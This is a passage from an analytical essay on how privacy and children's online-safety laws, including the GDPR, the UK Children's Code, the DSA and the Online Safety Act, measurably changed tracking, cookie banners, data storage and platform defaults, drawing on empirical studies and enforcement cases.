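Bamberger and Mulligan also give the example of Yahoo. In 2004 the company disclosed the identity of a dissident journalist, Shi Tao, to the Chinese government, which imprisoned him. Lawsuits, a congressional hearing and widespread condemnation followed, and Yahoo gave its privacy staff more power and resources. Several years later it fought demands for user data from the US National Security Agency in a secret court. They told Solove that the written law had not changed in the meantime. The case supports their view that internal staff matter, but Yahoo strengthened those staff because of lawsuits and damage to its reputation. The case also concerned how Yahoo answered governments, not how it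 designed a product.

Waldman initially presented his findings as a sign that the privacy officers' vision had not yet reached the engineers. His later work is more pessimistic. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he argues that companies respond to privacy law with symbols of compliance, such as toothless training, audits and paper trails, and that people mistake these for obedience to the law. He calls this legal endogeneity, because the companies a law is meant to control help define what counts as following it. He based the argument on interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance products, and on those firms' demonstrations and literature.

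Technology companies have spent millions of dollars and hired thousands of privacy professionals, lawyers and vendors, Waldman writes in *Industry Unbound*. Bamberger and Mulligan treat the growth of this profession as progress. Waldman asks in the book's *Introduction* (2021) why it has had little effect on the design of new technology, and answers that managers use bureaucracy to steer employees towards interpretations of privacy that suit the company. A later chapter, *Power, Practice, and Performance* (2021), adds that companies "hobble privacy offices", which would explain how a firm can employ many privacy staff and still ignore them. The research took nearly four years and included fieldwork inside companies and confidential documents, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *In Industry Unbound, Waldman Exposes how Big Tech Systematically Undermines Our Privacy*, which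 gives the book a stronger basis than interviews alone.

Both sides rely heavily on people describing their own work. Bamberger and Mulligan chose privacy officers with good reputations, mostly at large companies, and did not claim that their answers applied to companies in general. Such people have reason to emphasise their successes. Waldman found about a third of his interviewees through referrals and approached others at conferences or through a mailing list. He didn't claim a representative sample either, and those who agreed to talk may have had unusually strong opinions. An engineer who never met the privacy team also can't know whether it had already changed the requirements. Both accounts could therefore be accurate for the same company. Checking this would require interviewing privacy officers and engineers on the same project and comparing their answers with the released product.

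### When each account is more likely to hold

The main disagreement is about the effect of vagueness. Bamberger and Mulligan think a broad duty gives privacy officers room to ask for more than the legal minimum. Waldman thinks that when a duty has no clear meaning, companies substitute the simpler ideas of notice and security. Both effects are possible, because whoever interprets a vague duty has power over what it requires. The duty may grow if the interpreter is a senior privacy officer with staff on the design teams and a regulator who asks searching questions. It is likely to shrink if the interpreter is an engineer with a deadline, an outside lawyer worried about litigation or a vendor selling audits.

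The hopeful account is most likely to hold at large companies with reputations to protect. The start-up engineers in Waldman's study "didn't really think about privacy", and neither did their executives. But the Google interviews show that size isn't enough.

Waldman's own evidence partly supports Bamberger and Mulligan on the value of an active regulator. Engineers at companies that had been under strong regulatory orders could describe specific ways they built privacy into their products. One said that nobody wanted to be responsible for another such order. Google and Facebook were also under FTC orders, yet Waldman judged that neither had a particularly good reputation for privacy. He concluded that an order works only if it demands more than a "comprehensive privacy program" and senior managers support it. He didn't name the companies where orders seemed to work, so outsiders can't check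 whether the engineers' answers matched their products.

Even where a duty changes how a company behaves, it may not affect the practices that earn money. For *Implementing GDPR* (2024), Zhang, Ebbers and Martin interviewed nine experts from seven companies six years after enforcement of the GDPR began. They found that organisations had become more cautious with data but were not collecting less of it. Perhaps privacy staff could influence how companies handled data but not whether they collected it. However, the companies might have collected even more without the law, and nine interviews can't rule that out. The experts also attributed the caution partly to demand from the market and users.

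A more specific duty might be weakened less as a company puts it into practice. Bamberger and Mulligan warn that when rules are too detailed, companies follow the rule and forget its purpose, but their French and Spanish examples mainly concern formal procedures. A rule that children's accounts must be private by default is just as specific, but it describes the product itself. Lawyers have less to interpret, engineers can't satisfy it with encryption, and a regulator can check it by opening an account, as the Irish regulator's staff did with Instagram. But such a rule addresses only the risks its drafters foresaw. For a new kind of product, the company would again depend on whoever interprets the broader duty.

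## What privacy law measurably changed in products

Outsiders can measure some of what companies shipped by inspecting the code or traffic of their websites and apps, whereas interviews can show how lawyers and engineers understood the GDPR. Several research teams have compared products or data flows before and after the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018.

These studies test the GDPR as a whole and can't isolate the effect of Article 25, the design duty. It took effect on the same day as stricter consent rules, new rights for users and much larger fines, so any of these could have caused a change. But if the whole law left a practice unchanged, Article 25 probably did too.

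### Tracking on websites

Most websites load code from outside vendors that sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. Many of these vendors receive an identifier that lets them recognise the same person on other sites. The number of vendors is a crude measure of privacy, since one vendor may collect more data than ten others, but researchers can count them on thousands of sites.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018 while appearing to be a user in France. A week after the GDPR took effect, the number of ties between sites and vendors had fallen by 15%. Three-quarters of the fall came within a two-day window around the deadline, and few other explanations fit such an abrupt change. But the total had recovered by the end of the year. Ties to advertising vendors had fallen the most,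 by 24%, and were still down 6% at that point.

The GDPR's effect may have persisted despite the rebound. Websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade, so without the GDPR the total might have ended the year even higher. Johnson and colleagues couldn't measure this because the GDPR also covers foreign sites that serve Europeans, which left them without a clean control group. Weak enforcement may also explain the rebound. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and in the meantime companies settled among themselves what compliance meant, much as Waldman's account of symbolic compliance predicts.

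Sites with a small share of European users cut the most vendors. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because regulators calculate the maximum fine from a company's worldwide revenue. A site with few European visitors risked a large fine over a small part of its business, and it could reduce that risk at little cost by dropping vendors for those visitors. Complying threatened more of a site's revenue if it depended on European advertising.

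The cuts also favoured the largest vendors. Sites were more likely to keep Google and Facebook than smaller firms, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17% within a week. The increase was similar whether or not a site asked for consent, which suggests that it came from websites' choices rather than users'. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, concludes from such findings that small and medium-sized firms are at a growing disadvantage. That may go too far, since overall concentration had returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018, although in advertising it was still 6.3% higher.

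A longer study did have a comparison group. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, followed 294 publishers from May 2017 to December 2019. They counted a publisher as European if it had a European web domain or received more traffic from the EU than from elsewhere. The averages they report, from which the "after" figures below follow by arithmetic, give this comparison:

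| Average number of trackers | 67 EU publishers | 227 non-EU publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the GDPR | 16.6 | 9.3 |
| After the GDPR | 22.8 | 19.4 |
| Increase | 6.2 | 10.1 |

Both groups of publishers added trackers, but those in the EU added about four fewer. As a result, EU publishers had 14.79% fewer trackers than they would have had if they had added as many as the others. On this evidence, the GDPR slowed the growth of tracking but did not reverse it.

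The estimate may understate the law's effect, because some non-EU publishers may also have cut trackers to be safe. But the non-EU group started with far fewer trackers and may have been catching up, in which case some of the gap would have opened without the law and the estimate would overstate its effect.

Miller and colleagues found the clearest reduction in trackers that collect and share personal data, and only a limited effect on advertising trackers. Johnson and colleagues found that the reduction lasted in advertising. Miller's team compared European publishers with foreign ones, while Johnson's compared sites with their own past, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But it remains unclear whether the law had much lasting effect on advertising, which pays for most tracking.

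None of this seems to have driven many websites out of business. *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers?* (Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues, 2022) followed 909 news and media sites in the EU and the United States until November 2019. Both groups reduced tracking at first, but it rebounded on European sites some months later. The strongest and longest-lasting cuts came from sites with a small fraction of European visitors, which supports the idea that companies changed most where doing so was least expensive. The 2026 version by Lefrere and colleagues reports that European sites reduced tracking and added consent tools at higher rates than American ones, published as much new content, and were no more likely to close. The American sites are an imperfect comparison because the GDPR also applied to them when Europeans visited.

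### Apps that stayed and apps that disappeared

Mobile apps show less sign of redesign. For *Before and after GDPR* (2021), Kollnig, Binns and colleagues downloaded nearly a million Android apps from the UK Google Play store in 2017 and another million in early 2020, when EU law still bound the UK. They searched each app's code for web addresses belonging to tracking companies. The median app contained addresses from five such companies in both years. The share of apps with at least one tracker address rose from 88% to 91%. In children's apps, the median fell from six companies to five.

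Kollnig and colleagues had no comparison group, so they make no claim about cause. Tracking in apps might have grown without the GDPR, as it did on websites outside the EU. Their method also can't show whether an app waits for the user's consent before it contacts a tracking company. About a quarter of the 2020 apps had received no update since the GDPR took effect.

Only 34% of the 2017 apps were still in the store in 2020, so most of the second sample consisted of apps that were not in the first. Many developers must have built their apps after the GDPR became law, when they could have followed data protection by design from the start, but they still included about as many trackers as before.

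In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019. They conclude that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimate that the lost apps reduced the benefit to consumers by about a third.

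If the GDPR caused this, companies responded mainly by withdrawing products instead of redesigning them. However, Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at about the same time. The number of apps began falling in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, and there was no comparable collapse in Apple's App Store, although the same law applied there. The estimate of a third is therefore probably too high, because it includes apps that Google removed for its own reasons.

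NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the same research, adds that European apps became less intrusive. Developers may have redesigned their apps, but the average would also have improved if the most intrusive apps had left the market. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare the surviving apps with their own earlier versions.

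### The data that firms store

Data minimisation should also reduce how much data companies keep. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, using records from one of the largest cloud-computing providers. Their main sample covers more than 37,000 firms in software, services, manufacturing and other industries, about half in the EU and half in the United States. They compared European firms with American firms in the same industry that had used similar amounts of cloud storage before the GDPR.

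European firms stored about 13% less data than expected from the comparison group in the first year after the GDPR took effect, and 26% less in the second. Unlike the cut in website vendors, this effect grew over time. European firms and the comparison group had followed similar trends before May 2018, which makes the comparison more credible. The researchers also looked for signs that European customers had moved their data to other providers or their own machines, and found none that could explain the result.

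The firms' use of computing power also fell, by 15% relative to American firms, so they did more than delete data that nobody used, which would not have reduced it. The figures show that European firms held less data than they would have if they had followed the American trend, but not that they held less than before. This helps to explain why the nine experts interviewed by Zhang, Ebbers and Martin could report that organisations were not collecting less, since a firm can add data more slowly than it otherwise would and still be adding data.

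Demirer and colleagues estimate that firms behaved as if the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 22%. A company can respond to a higher cost by using less data, without redesigning its products. Manufacturers reduced their data storage most, by 40%, compared with 25% for software firms and 18% for other service firms. One explanation the researchers offer is that data is less essential to making goods.

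The study leaves out multinational firms because the GDPR covers only some of their data, which seriously limits what it can show about large technology companies. It also can't show what kind of data the firms gave up. The 26% fall could include sensitive customer profiles or merely duplicate records, and the difference matters to users.

### Consent banners and the missing button

Cookie banners show how a general rule becomes a specific design. An older EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires a website to get consent before it places non-essential cookies, the small files that trackers use to recognise a browser. The GDPR added that users must give this consent freely, but it doesn't say what buttons a banner needs. This is a consent duty, so a site can meet it without changing how it tracks users who agree. But the banner's layout is a design choice, and regulators gradually turned the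 general standard into a demand about one button.

At first companies interpreted the standard in their own favour. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, audited consent banners for interface tricks that steer users towards a choice. From 10,000 popular websites, they collected banners supplied by the UK's leading consent platforms, which sell ready-made banners to website owners. Researchers in this period found that some banners had boxes already ticked and others treated continued browsing as agreement. Banners commonly put "accept" on the first screen and made users click through to another to refuse. Gundelach and Herrmann (2023), in *Cookiescanner*, link that practice to the French regulator's later fine on Google.

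Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 countries for *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*. Among the 2,479 sites that showed a banner throughout the study period, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.94% in September 2018 to 30.66% in September 2024. The archives miss about half of all banners, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. One of the researchers also works for the CNIL, the French regulator whose enforcement the study evaluates.

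The CNIL, France's privacy regulator, published a recommendation on cookies in 2020 and gave companies until March 2021 to comply. Dimova and colleagues found no clear rise in reject buttons on French sites after either the recommendation or the deadline. On 31 December 2021, the CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for not putting a way to refuse cookies on the same screen as "accept". By March 2022, 16% more French sites complied, and a further 22% did so by September. Google announced in April 2022 that it would redesign its cookie banner, and it made the change across the EU.

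The sequence suggests that in France a precise demand wasn't enough until a large fine made it credible. However, the percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. Only 81 French sites in the sample showed a banner throughout, so at most a few dozen sites produced the jump. The researchers also counted a reject option on any screen, while the CNIL had objected to companies leaving it off the first one.

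Comparisons between countries give stronger evidence for guidance than the French case does. Across 23 countries, the share of banners with a reject option correlated at 0.62 with whether the regulator had published guidelines, and at 0.42 with the number of cookie cases it had pursued. Denmark had the highest share, 61% in 2024, with guidelines and 15 cases but no recorded fines. The correlation doesn't prove that guidelines raised the share, since a regulator that writes them may be more active in other ways. Slovakia reached 43% with no recorded cases or guidelines, perhaps because its websites copied changes made elsewhere.

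### noyb's complaints

The Austrian campaign group noyb showed that a private organisation could also enforce such a specific demand. In May 2021, before filing formal complaints with regulators, it wrote to the owners of more than 500 websites that used banners from OneTrust, one of the largest consent platforms. According to Dimova and colleagues, 42% of the sites had corrected their problems by August. Many of these corrections were probably partial, because noyb still filed 422 formal complaints.

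The share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022. That period includes a second wave of noyb complaints and the French fines, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the campaign. But sites made corrections by August 2021, before the French decision and before any regulator had ruled on these complaints, so the prospect of a formal case was enough to get some owners to make changes.

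noyb could raise the same objection with hundreds of sites because anyone can see whether a consent banner has a reject button, and each owner knew what to change. The general standard of freely given consent would have been harder to apply this way, because a company can argue that its banner is fair and a lawyer has to answer each argument. Even so, regulators did not always agree on what the law required. Italian guidelines, for example, discouraged giving refusal the same prominence as acceptance.

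Consent platforms did little to spread the change, although a new default in their software could have reached thousands of sites. In 2024, 55% of Cookiebot's banners had a reject option, compared with 13% of those from Cookies Consent. Banners that websites built themselves improved at about the same times as platform banners, so Dimova and colleagues conclude that website owners made most of the changes. Regulators usually pursue the owners, and some platforms sell tools for testing which design gets the most people to accept.

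### What happens after a user clicks "reject"

Progress has been limited even on consent banners. A 2025 follow-up by Nouwens and other colleagues, cited by Dimova and colleagues, found that only 15% of banners on the 10,000 most popular websites in several countries met minimal GDPR requirements. Those requirements cover more than having a reject button, which may be why the figure is only about half the 31% with a reject option.

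A reject button also doesn't guarantee that tracking stops. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, reports that many sites install tracking cookies before the user answers or keep collecting data after a refusal. For *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025), researchers visited 20,000 popular websites, accepting cookies on the first half and rejecting them on the second. On sites where they refused, the browser still sent tracking companies cookies accepted on the earlier sites. Accepting once, perhaps because a site offers no easy way to refuse, can therefore weaken a user's later refusals on other sites.

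The specific demand worked best on the part of the product that outsiders could see. A regulator can find a missing button by opening a page, but to check whether a site honours a refusal, it must click the button, record the site's traffic and work out what each cookie does. The European Commission has proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would let users set their preference once, for example in their browser, which would pass it to every site. Dimova and colleagues support the idea because it would leave companies less room to design manipulative banners. But advertising systems often send a user's data to other companies with a note that the user has refused, and rely on the recipients to discard the data. A browser signal would not prevent this unless the rule also stopped the site from sending the data.

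## Children's design codes and online safety laws

The UK's Children's Code is a better test than European cookie law of whether a specific design duty changes products. The code listed many of the required settings in advance and gave companies a deadline for changing them. Under cookie law, regulators had to work out over several years what a fair consent banner looked like.

### How the Children's Code works

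Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who chairs the 5Rights Foundation, secured the code through an amendment to the Data Protection Act 2018, which required the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, to write it. Elizabeth Denham, then the commissioner, and Steve Wood, then a deputy commissioner, wrote in an article for IAPP that they had expected resistance mainly from technology companies. They were surprised by the reaction from the news media, which worried about access to its content and about its advertising. The ICO reassured publishers that they should not need formal age verification.

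The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code covers apps, games, websites, connected toys and other online services that use personal data and that children in the UK are likely to use, even if the company did not intend them for children. It counts everyone under 18 as a child, whereas COPPA, the main American law on children's online privacy, protects only children under 13. COPPA applies to services directed at children under 13, and to other services only if the company knows it is collecting personal data from a child under 13.

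Some of the 15 standards are close to engineering instructions. The ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022) requires companies to set privacy settings to high by default unless they can demonstrate a compelling reason not to. Location tracking must be off by default, and an option that shows a child's location to other people must return to "off" after each session. Profiling, which uses data about a person to predict what they will like or do, as recommender and advertising systems do, must also be off by default. A company that does profile children must protect them from harmful effects, such as being shown content that damages their health. The code also prohibits nudges that lead children to provide unnecessary data or weaken their privacy settings.

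Other standards need much more interpretation. The first standard makes the best interests of the child "a primary consideration" in design. Denham and Wood explain that when a child's interests and commercial value are finely balanced, the child's should prevail, but a company still decides how the two compare. Livingstone and colleagues, whose work Wood cites, found evidence of people misunderstanding or even misusing the phrase "best interests of the child".

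Companies can apply the code without knowing exactly which users are children. They may either establish users' ages with a level of certainty that suits the risk or give every user the protections meant for children.

The code explains how existing data protection law, including Article 25, applies to children. The ICO and the courts must take it into account, but the ICO can fine a company only if it shows a breach of the underlying law. The maximum penalty is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Parliament has since moved part of the code's substance into data protection law itself. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the Data (Use and Access) Act amended the UK's version of Article 25 to require "particular regard to children's higher protection matters". CMS's *UK data protection* dates the change to 5 February 2026.

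The code took effect on 2 September 2020, and companies had a year to conform, the longest transition the ICO could allow. A draft had been public since 2019.

### Two counts of what companies changed

Wood's 2024 study, the main source for what happened next, records 128 changes, about a third of them from 2021. Meta announced 61, TikTok 31, Google 25 and Snap 11. Wood classed 63 as "by default", 37 as tools, 21 as information and seven as support, such as better ways to report abuse.

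His "by default" category is broader than the protective defaults described earlier. It includes any new permanent feature that protects children without their having to act, including initial settings, age checks, content filters and adjustments to recommender systems. Instagram's 2019 decision to ask new users for a birthdate and its decision to make under-16s' accounts private both fall into this category. The statement that about half the changes were defaults is true only in this wider sense.

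Children and Screens, an American research institute, made a similar count. In *UK Age-Appropriate Design Code Impact Assessment*, Mootz and Blocker found 91 changes on six platforms that they said were made "because of" the code. But they selected announcements of changes that brought a platform closer to complying with the code, which can't show why the company made them. A filter for bullying comments would qualify even if the company had built it to satisfy advertisers. Their examples include an Instagram system that looks for bullying in photos, although the code concerns personal data and, as Denham and Wood emphasise, does not require content moderation.

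The two counts are also not fully independent, because Wood checked his list against theirs and added a few changes he had missed. Their totals measure different things, as does the total in Wood's second study:

| | Wood (2024) | Mootz and Blocker | Wood (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2017 to early 2024 | May 2018 to September 2023 | 2024 to 2026 |
| Coverage | Meta, Google, TikTok, Snap | YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram, Amazon Marketplace, Google Search | 70 platforms, including games and AI chatbots |
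| Changes | 128 | 91 | 108 |
| Largest category | "By default" | Youth safety and wellbeing | User tools, at the four largest companies |

All three rely on what companies chose to publicise. People told Wood's team about major changes that companies had never announced, so the real totals are higher. But an announced feature would still count even if the company later weakened it or it never worked well.

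### How much of this the code caused

The 2021 peak supports the view that the code led to the changes, although other pressures peaked in the same year. The type of change is stronger evidence. Between 2017 and 2020 the four companies mostly added tools, but in 2021 they turned to defaults, which the code specifically required. A company concerned only about its reputation could have announced another set of parental controls.

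Instagram and TikTok made accounts private by default for under-16s, but the code also covers 16- and 17-year-olds. Under the code, companies should consider children's different ages, so a lower threshold was not necessarily a breach. Still, the companies chose for themselves how far to apply the code's general idea.

The free gaming site Poki provides better geographic evidence of the code's effect than the large platforms do. The 5Rights Foundation approached Poki with evidence that it was tracking children by default, sharing their data with other companies and nudging them to lower their privacy protections. After eight months of discussions, Poki set privacy to high by default, restricted cookies, stopped precise location tracking and replaced profile-based advertising with adverts chosen to fit the page. It made these changes only in the UK, but for all users there, including adults.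 Concern for its reputation or its users would not explain why Poki limited the changes to the UK. However, the campaigners may also have been essential, since the code was already available when they approached Poki. The account also comes from 5Rights, which had good reason to publicise a success.

In 2021, Google credited the code when it addressed the UK Parliament, while Instagram credited its own research for its private-by-default setting. That year, a Snap vice president told the US Senate that the company had complied with the code and was considering how to apply it in other markets. Denham and Wood, who both helped to create the code, report that an unnamed major technology company told them the code had affected it more than GDPR enforcement had.

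Wood had a personal stake in concluding that the code worked, because he had overseen its development and introduction in his former job. But his second report is far less favourable to regulators, which suggests that loyalty did not determine his findings.

The companies made the 2021 changes without being fined under the code. The ICO asked 55 companies in writing how they were conforming, which led to 11 audits and the assessment of 44 companies, but by spring 2024 it had taken no formal action under the code itself. In 2023 it fined TikTok £12.7 million for breaching the GDPR by using the data of children under 13, and TikTok appealed. The ICO estimated that up to 1.4 million children under 13 used the app in the UK in 2020.

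French websites, by contrast, showed no clear response to a deadline on cookie banners until the regulator fined Google and Facebook. One possible reason the Children's Code needed less force is that Congress and the Irish regulator were pressing the same companies over children at the same time. Another is that a private account costs a platform less than an easy way to refuse tracking, because a teenager with a private account still watches videos and sees adverts. If cost is the main reason, the code's success with defaults is weak evidence that a similar code could change features that keep people watching.

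### What the newer laws added

The UK's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, goes beyond data protection. It requires companies to assess the risks their services pose to children, including risks from design, and to take proportionate steps to reduce them. Companies must also keep children from seeing certain material, such as pornography, using age checks where necessary. Much of the Act therefore imposes duties about content, which companies meet partly through design. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, recommends specific measures in codes of practice, and its codes on children took effect in July 2025.

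The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms that children can use to provide a high level of privacy, safety and security. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks from their design every year and reduce them. All platforms must not show profile-based adverts to anyone they are reasonably certain is a child.

In responding to two DSA rules, the four companies Wood studied changed their defaults only where the law required it. The DSA prohibits profile-based advertising to children, and all four stopped it. It also requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, but doesn't specify which feed users should see first. All four companies met this rule with a setting that users have to switch on.

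Threats of quick action have also worked under the DSA. TikTok Lite, a version of the TikTok app, offered users rewards such as gift vouchers for watching videos. In April 2024 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had assessed the risks before launch, and said it was minded to suspend the app's operation in the EU while it investigated. TikTok suspended the rewards before the Commission could act. The cause of this change is unusually clear, because the threat was specific and the company responded almost immediately. But the rewards were only an addition to TikTok's business, and the Commission has made slower progress on features central to these products. It opened a wider case against TikTok in February 2024, covering addictive design among other subjects, and its July 2026 findings against autoplay and similar features on Instagram and Facebook were still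 preliminary.

In May 2026, the British regulator Ofcom reported what the main platforms had agreed to do to protect children. Snap promised to adopt all of Ofcom's recommended anti-grooming measures, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom says major platforms will introduce new child safety measures*. It would block adult strangers from contacting children by default and stop encouraging children to add people they didn't know. Roblox would let parents switch off chat for under-16s, and Meta would hide teenagers' lists of connections by default, according to CARE's *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026). TikTok and YouTube did not commit to significant changes to their feeds, which they said were already safe for children. Ofcom disputed this, citing its own research.

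Companies have conceded most on who can see or contact a child, and least on what recommender systems show children. Wood recorded changes to recommender systems, mostly in 2022 and 2023 as the two laws approached. In November 2023, for example, YouTube limited how often it repeatedly recommended certain videos to teenagers, such as those idealising particular body weights. This restricted a category of video but did not change the system's objective.

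### From defaults back to tools

Wood's 2026 study covers the period when these laws were coming into force. Its discouraging main finding, mentioned earlier, was that the four largest companies had turned from protective defaults to user tools. According to the 5Rights Foundation, few platforms answered his questions, and several large ones cited a lack of resources. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) adds that there is little independently audited evidence on how well many of the tools work or how many people use them.

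Among smaller platforms, by contrast, defaults remained the most common type of change. But these changes often meant age assurance, which 46 of the 70 platforms used in some form. Facial age estimation was the most common method, while 11 platforms still relied only on users declaring their own age. An age check may let a platform provide better defaults, or it may just keep some children out of an otherwise unchanged product.

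5Rights Foundation's *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children* attributes the large companies' shift to weak enforcement, and argues that optional tools leave risky but profitable defaults untouched. A more innocent explanation is that these companies had already built the obvious defaults. The wording of the DSA may also have contributed, since it lists parental controls among the ways a large platform can reduce risks to children, which lets a company present these controls as compliance.

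Posos Devrani places much of the blame on section 49(1) of the Online Safety Act. Under this safe harbour, a company that adopts the measures in Ofcom's codes counts as having met the duty behind them. She argues that this makes the codes "ceilings rather than floors". Suppose Ofcom recommends three measures and a company's own research shows that a fourth would prevent more harm. Building the fourth costs money and adds nothing to the company's legal protection, so its managers have little reason to approve it. Wood's 2026 report also recommends removing the safe harbour.

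There is a reasonable case for keeping the safe harbour. It gives engineers a definite list to build from, which avoids the uncertainty companies faced under Article 25 of the GDPR, and Ofcom can add to the list as it learns more. CIPL (2026), a policy centre at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, supports protections for children "anchored in a balanced, risk-based approach". The companies made similar arguments while Parliament was considering the bill, and questioned whether the bill focused enough on outcomes. That position is in tension with a safe harbour, which rewards a company for adopting listed measures whatever their outcome.

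The safe harbour is also unlikely to be the main cause of the shift to tools. The four companies announced more tools in 2023 than in any other year covered by Wood's first study, two years before Ofcom's children's codes took effect. The Children's Code contains no equivalent guarantee, and the same companies were subject to it throughout. Snap's promises in 2026 show that it had yet to adopt all of a code's measures, so the safe harbour was not what kept it from doing more. Removing section 49(1) might encourage the most diligent companies to do more, but it would not make the others catch up.

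Enforcement could change companies' broader strategies. The law firm Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026* (2026) describes continuing action over personal data with a focus on children, and Wood found that the ICO, Ofcom and the Commission were all becoming more active in 2026. But when his report came out that May, he had seen no evidence yet that this had changed those strategies.

### Whether the protections work

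Counting changes doesn't measure whether children are safer. Wood cites some evidence that few people alter default settings, which suggests that protective defaults stay on for most accounts. But that research did not focus on children, and a teenager who wants a larger audience has more reason than most users to switch a private account to public.

Tools have a much poorer record. In 2024 the Washington Post, quoting people familiar with the matter at Meta, reported that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on, and that fewer than 10% of the parents using it had adjusted a setting. If both figures are right, parents had changed a setting for fewer than one teenager in a hundred. In an Ofcom survey of users aged 16 and over, about 26% had tried tools for filtering what they see, and 38% of that group, or roughly one user in ten overall, thought their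 experience had improved.

Instagram's Teen Accounts, the restricted accounts it began giving teenagers in 2024, combine default settings with tools. The finding cited earlier, that about two-thirds of Instagram's youth safety tools were broken or too hard to find, covers two different problems. Engineers can fix a broken filter, and a regulator can test whether they have. A tool that works but that nobody finds would need to be on by default, and the company would have to be persuaded to accept its effect on every teenager's use of the app.

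Even a well-designed default protects only the children whom the platform recognises as children, so a 12-year-old who registers as an adult gets an adult's settings. Posos Devrani cites a study by Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, carried out soon after Ofcom's children's codes took effect in July 2025. Almost half of the children thought age checks were easy to bypass, and around a third had bypassed one. More than a quarter of parents had allowed their child to do so. According to Digital Watch's *Online Safety Act brings progress, but UK children still face harm online*, many children also reported that what they saw was becoming more suitable for their age, although they still came across harmful content at high rates. One possible explanation is that the law improved the experience of children who gave their real age and did little for the rest.

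Platforms have a financial reason not to check users' ages too strictly. A Harvard-led study that Wood cites estimated that six platforms earned nearly $11 billion from advertising to American users under 18 in 2022. A company could lose some of those users if it made its checks stricter, but it keeps them when it makes their accounts private.

Governments have begun to restrict children's access to social media as well as its design. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, evaluated the first three months of the country's age restrictions in *Early days early insights* (2026). It warns that self-declared age isn't sufficient on its own, and plans further surveys to track how many children have accounts. In 2026 the UK government consulted on a minimum age for social media and on limits to infinite scroll and autoplay, in *Growing up online*. In June it announced a social media ban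 for under-16s, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital regulation* (2026). It then confirmed new default protections for 16- and 17-year-olds covering infinite scroll and overnight use.

Age bans and design laws may work against each other. If a ban succeeds, fewer children will need the design protections. But a 14-year-old who evades the ban by claiming to be 18 won't get the default settings meant for older teenagers, and the platform can claim not to know that the child is there. Wood warned in a 2024 report that bans went against the design laws' approach of making services suitable for the children who use them.

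### California's blocked code

California's legislature passed its own Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022 and invited companies to use the British code as guidance. The trade association NetChoice challenged the Act under the First Amendment, and a federal court blocked it in September 2023, before it took effect. The judge objected to provisions including those on age assurance and impact assessments, but accepted that using profiling to advertise harmful content to children causes them concrete harm.

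Denham and Wood argued in response that a design code is compatible with free expression. The British version limits how companies use children's data but doesn't tell them what to publish, and nobody challenged it in the UK courts in its first two years. That record is weak evidence in California's case, because British courts don't apply the First Amendment. The Copia Institute, a think tank, urged the appeals court to uphold the injunction. Techdirt's *The Copia Institute Tells The Ninth Circuit That The District Court Got* (2024) accuses states of trying to make the internet "a teenager-free zone". This objection is most persuasive against laws that require age checks, because a site worried about liability may find it cheaper to exclude teenagers than to redesign for them.

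The Californian Act may have influenced products even though it was blocked. Companies had a year to prepare for it before the injunction, and Mootz and Blocker acknowledge that their count may include changes made in response to it. Some of the 2023 changes that Wood links to European law could also have been responses to the Californian Act.

A narrower Californian law, which prohibits social media companies from using algorithmic feeds for children without a parent's consent, has done better in court. In August 2026 a federal judge again refused to block it and told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what users will find interesting aren't protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. By contrast, the judge in New Mexico's case against Meta said an order on ranking would probably violate the First Amendment. If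 the Californian law survives, children will get a feed without such algorithms by default, whereas the DSA only required companies to offer one.

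## Lawsuits over product design

California's children's code was a new statute, so companies could challenge it before it took effect. Lawsuits over product design rely on older, more general laws. A plaintiff may claim that a company deceived its customers, designed a product negligently or created a public nuisance (an interference with a community's health or safety). These laws have no rules on autoplay or private accounts, so a company learns exactly what it owes its users when a court finds against it or when it agrees to specific changes to settle the case.

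In 2026, American plaintiffs used laws of this kind to win two jury verdicts, a court order and settlements worth up to $18 billion. All involved Meta, and one verdict was also against YouTube.

### Early orders from the Federal Trade Commission

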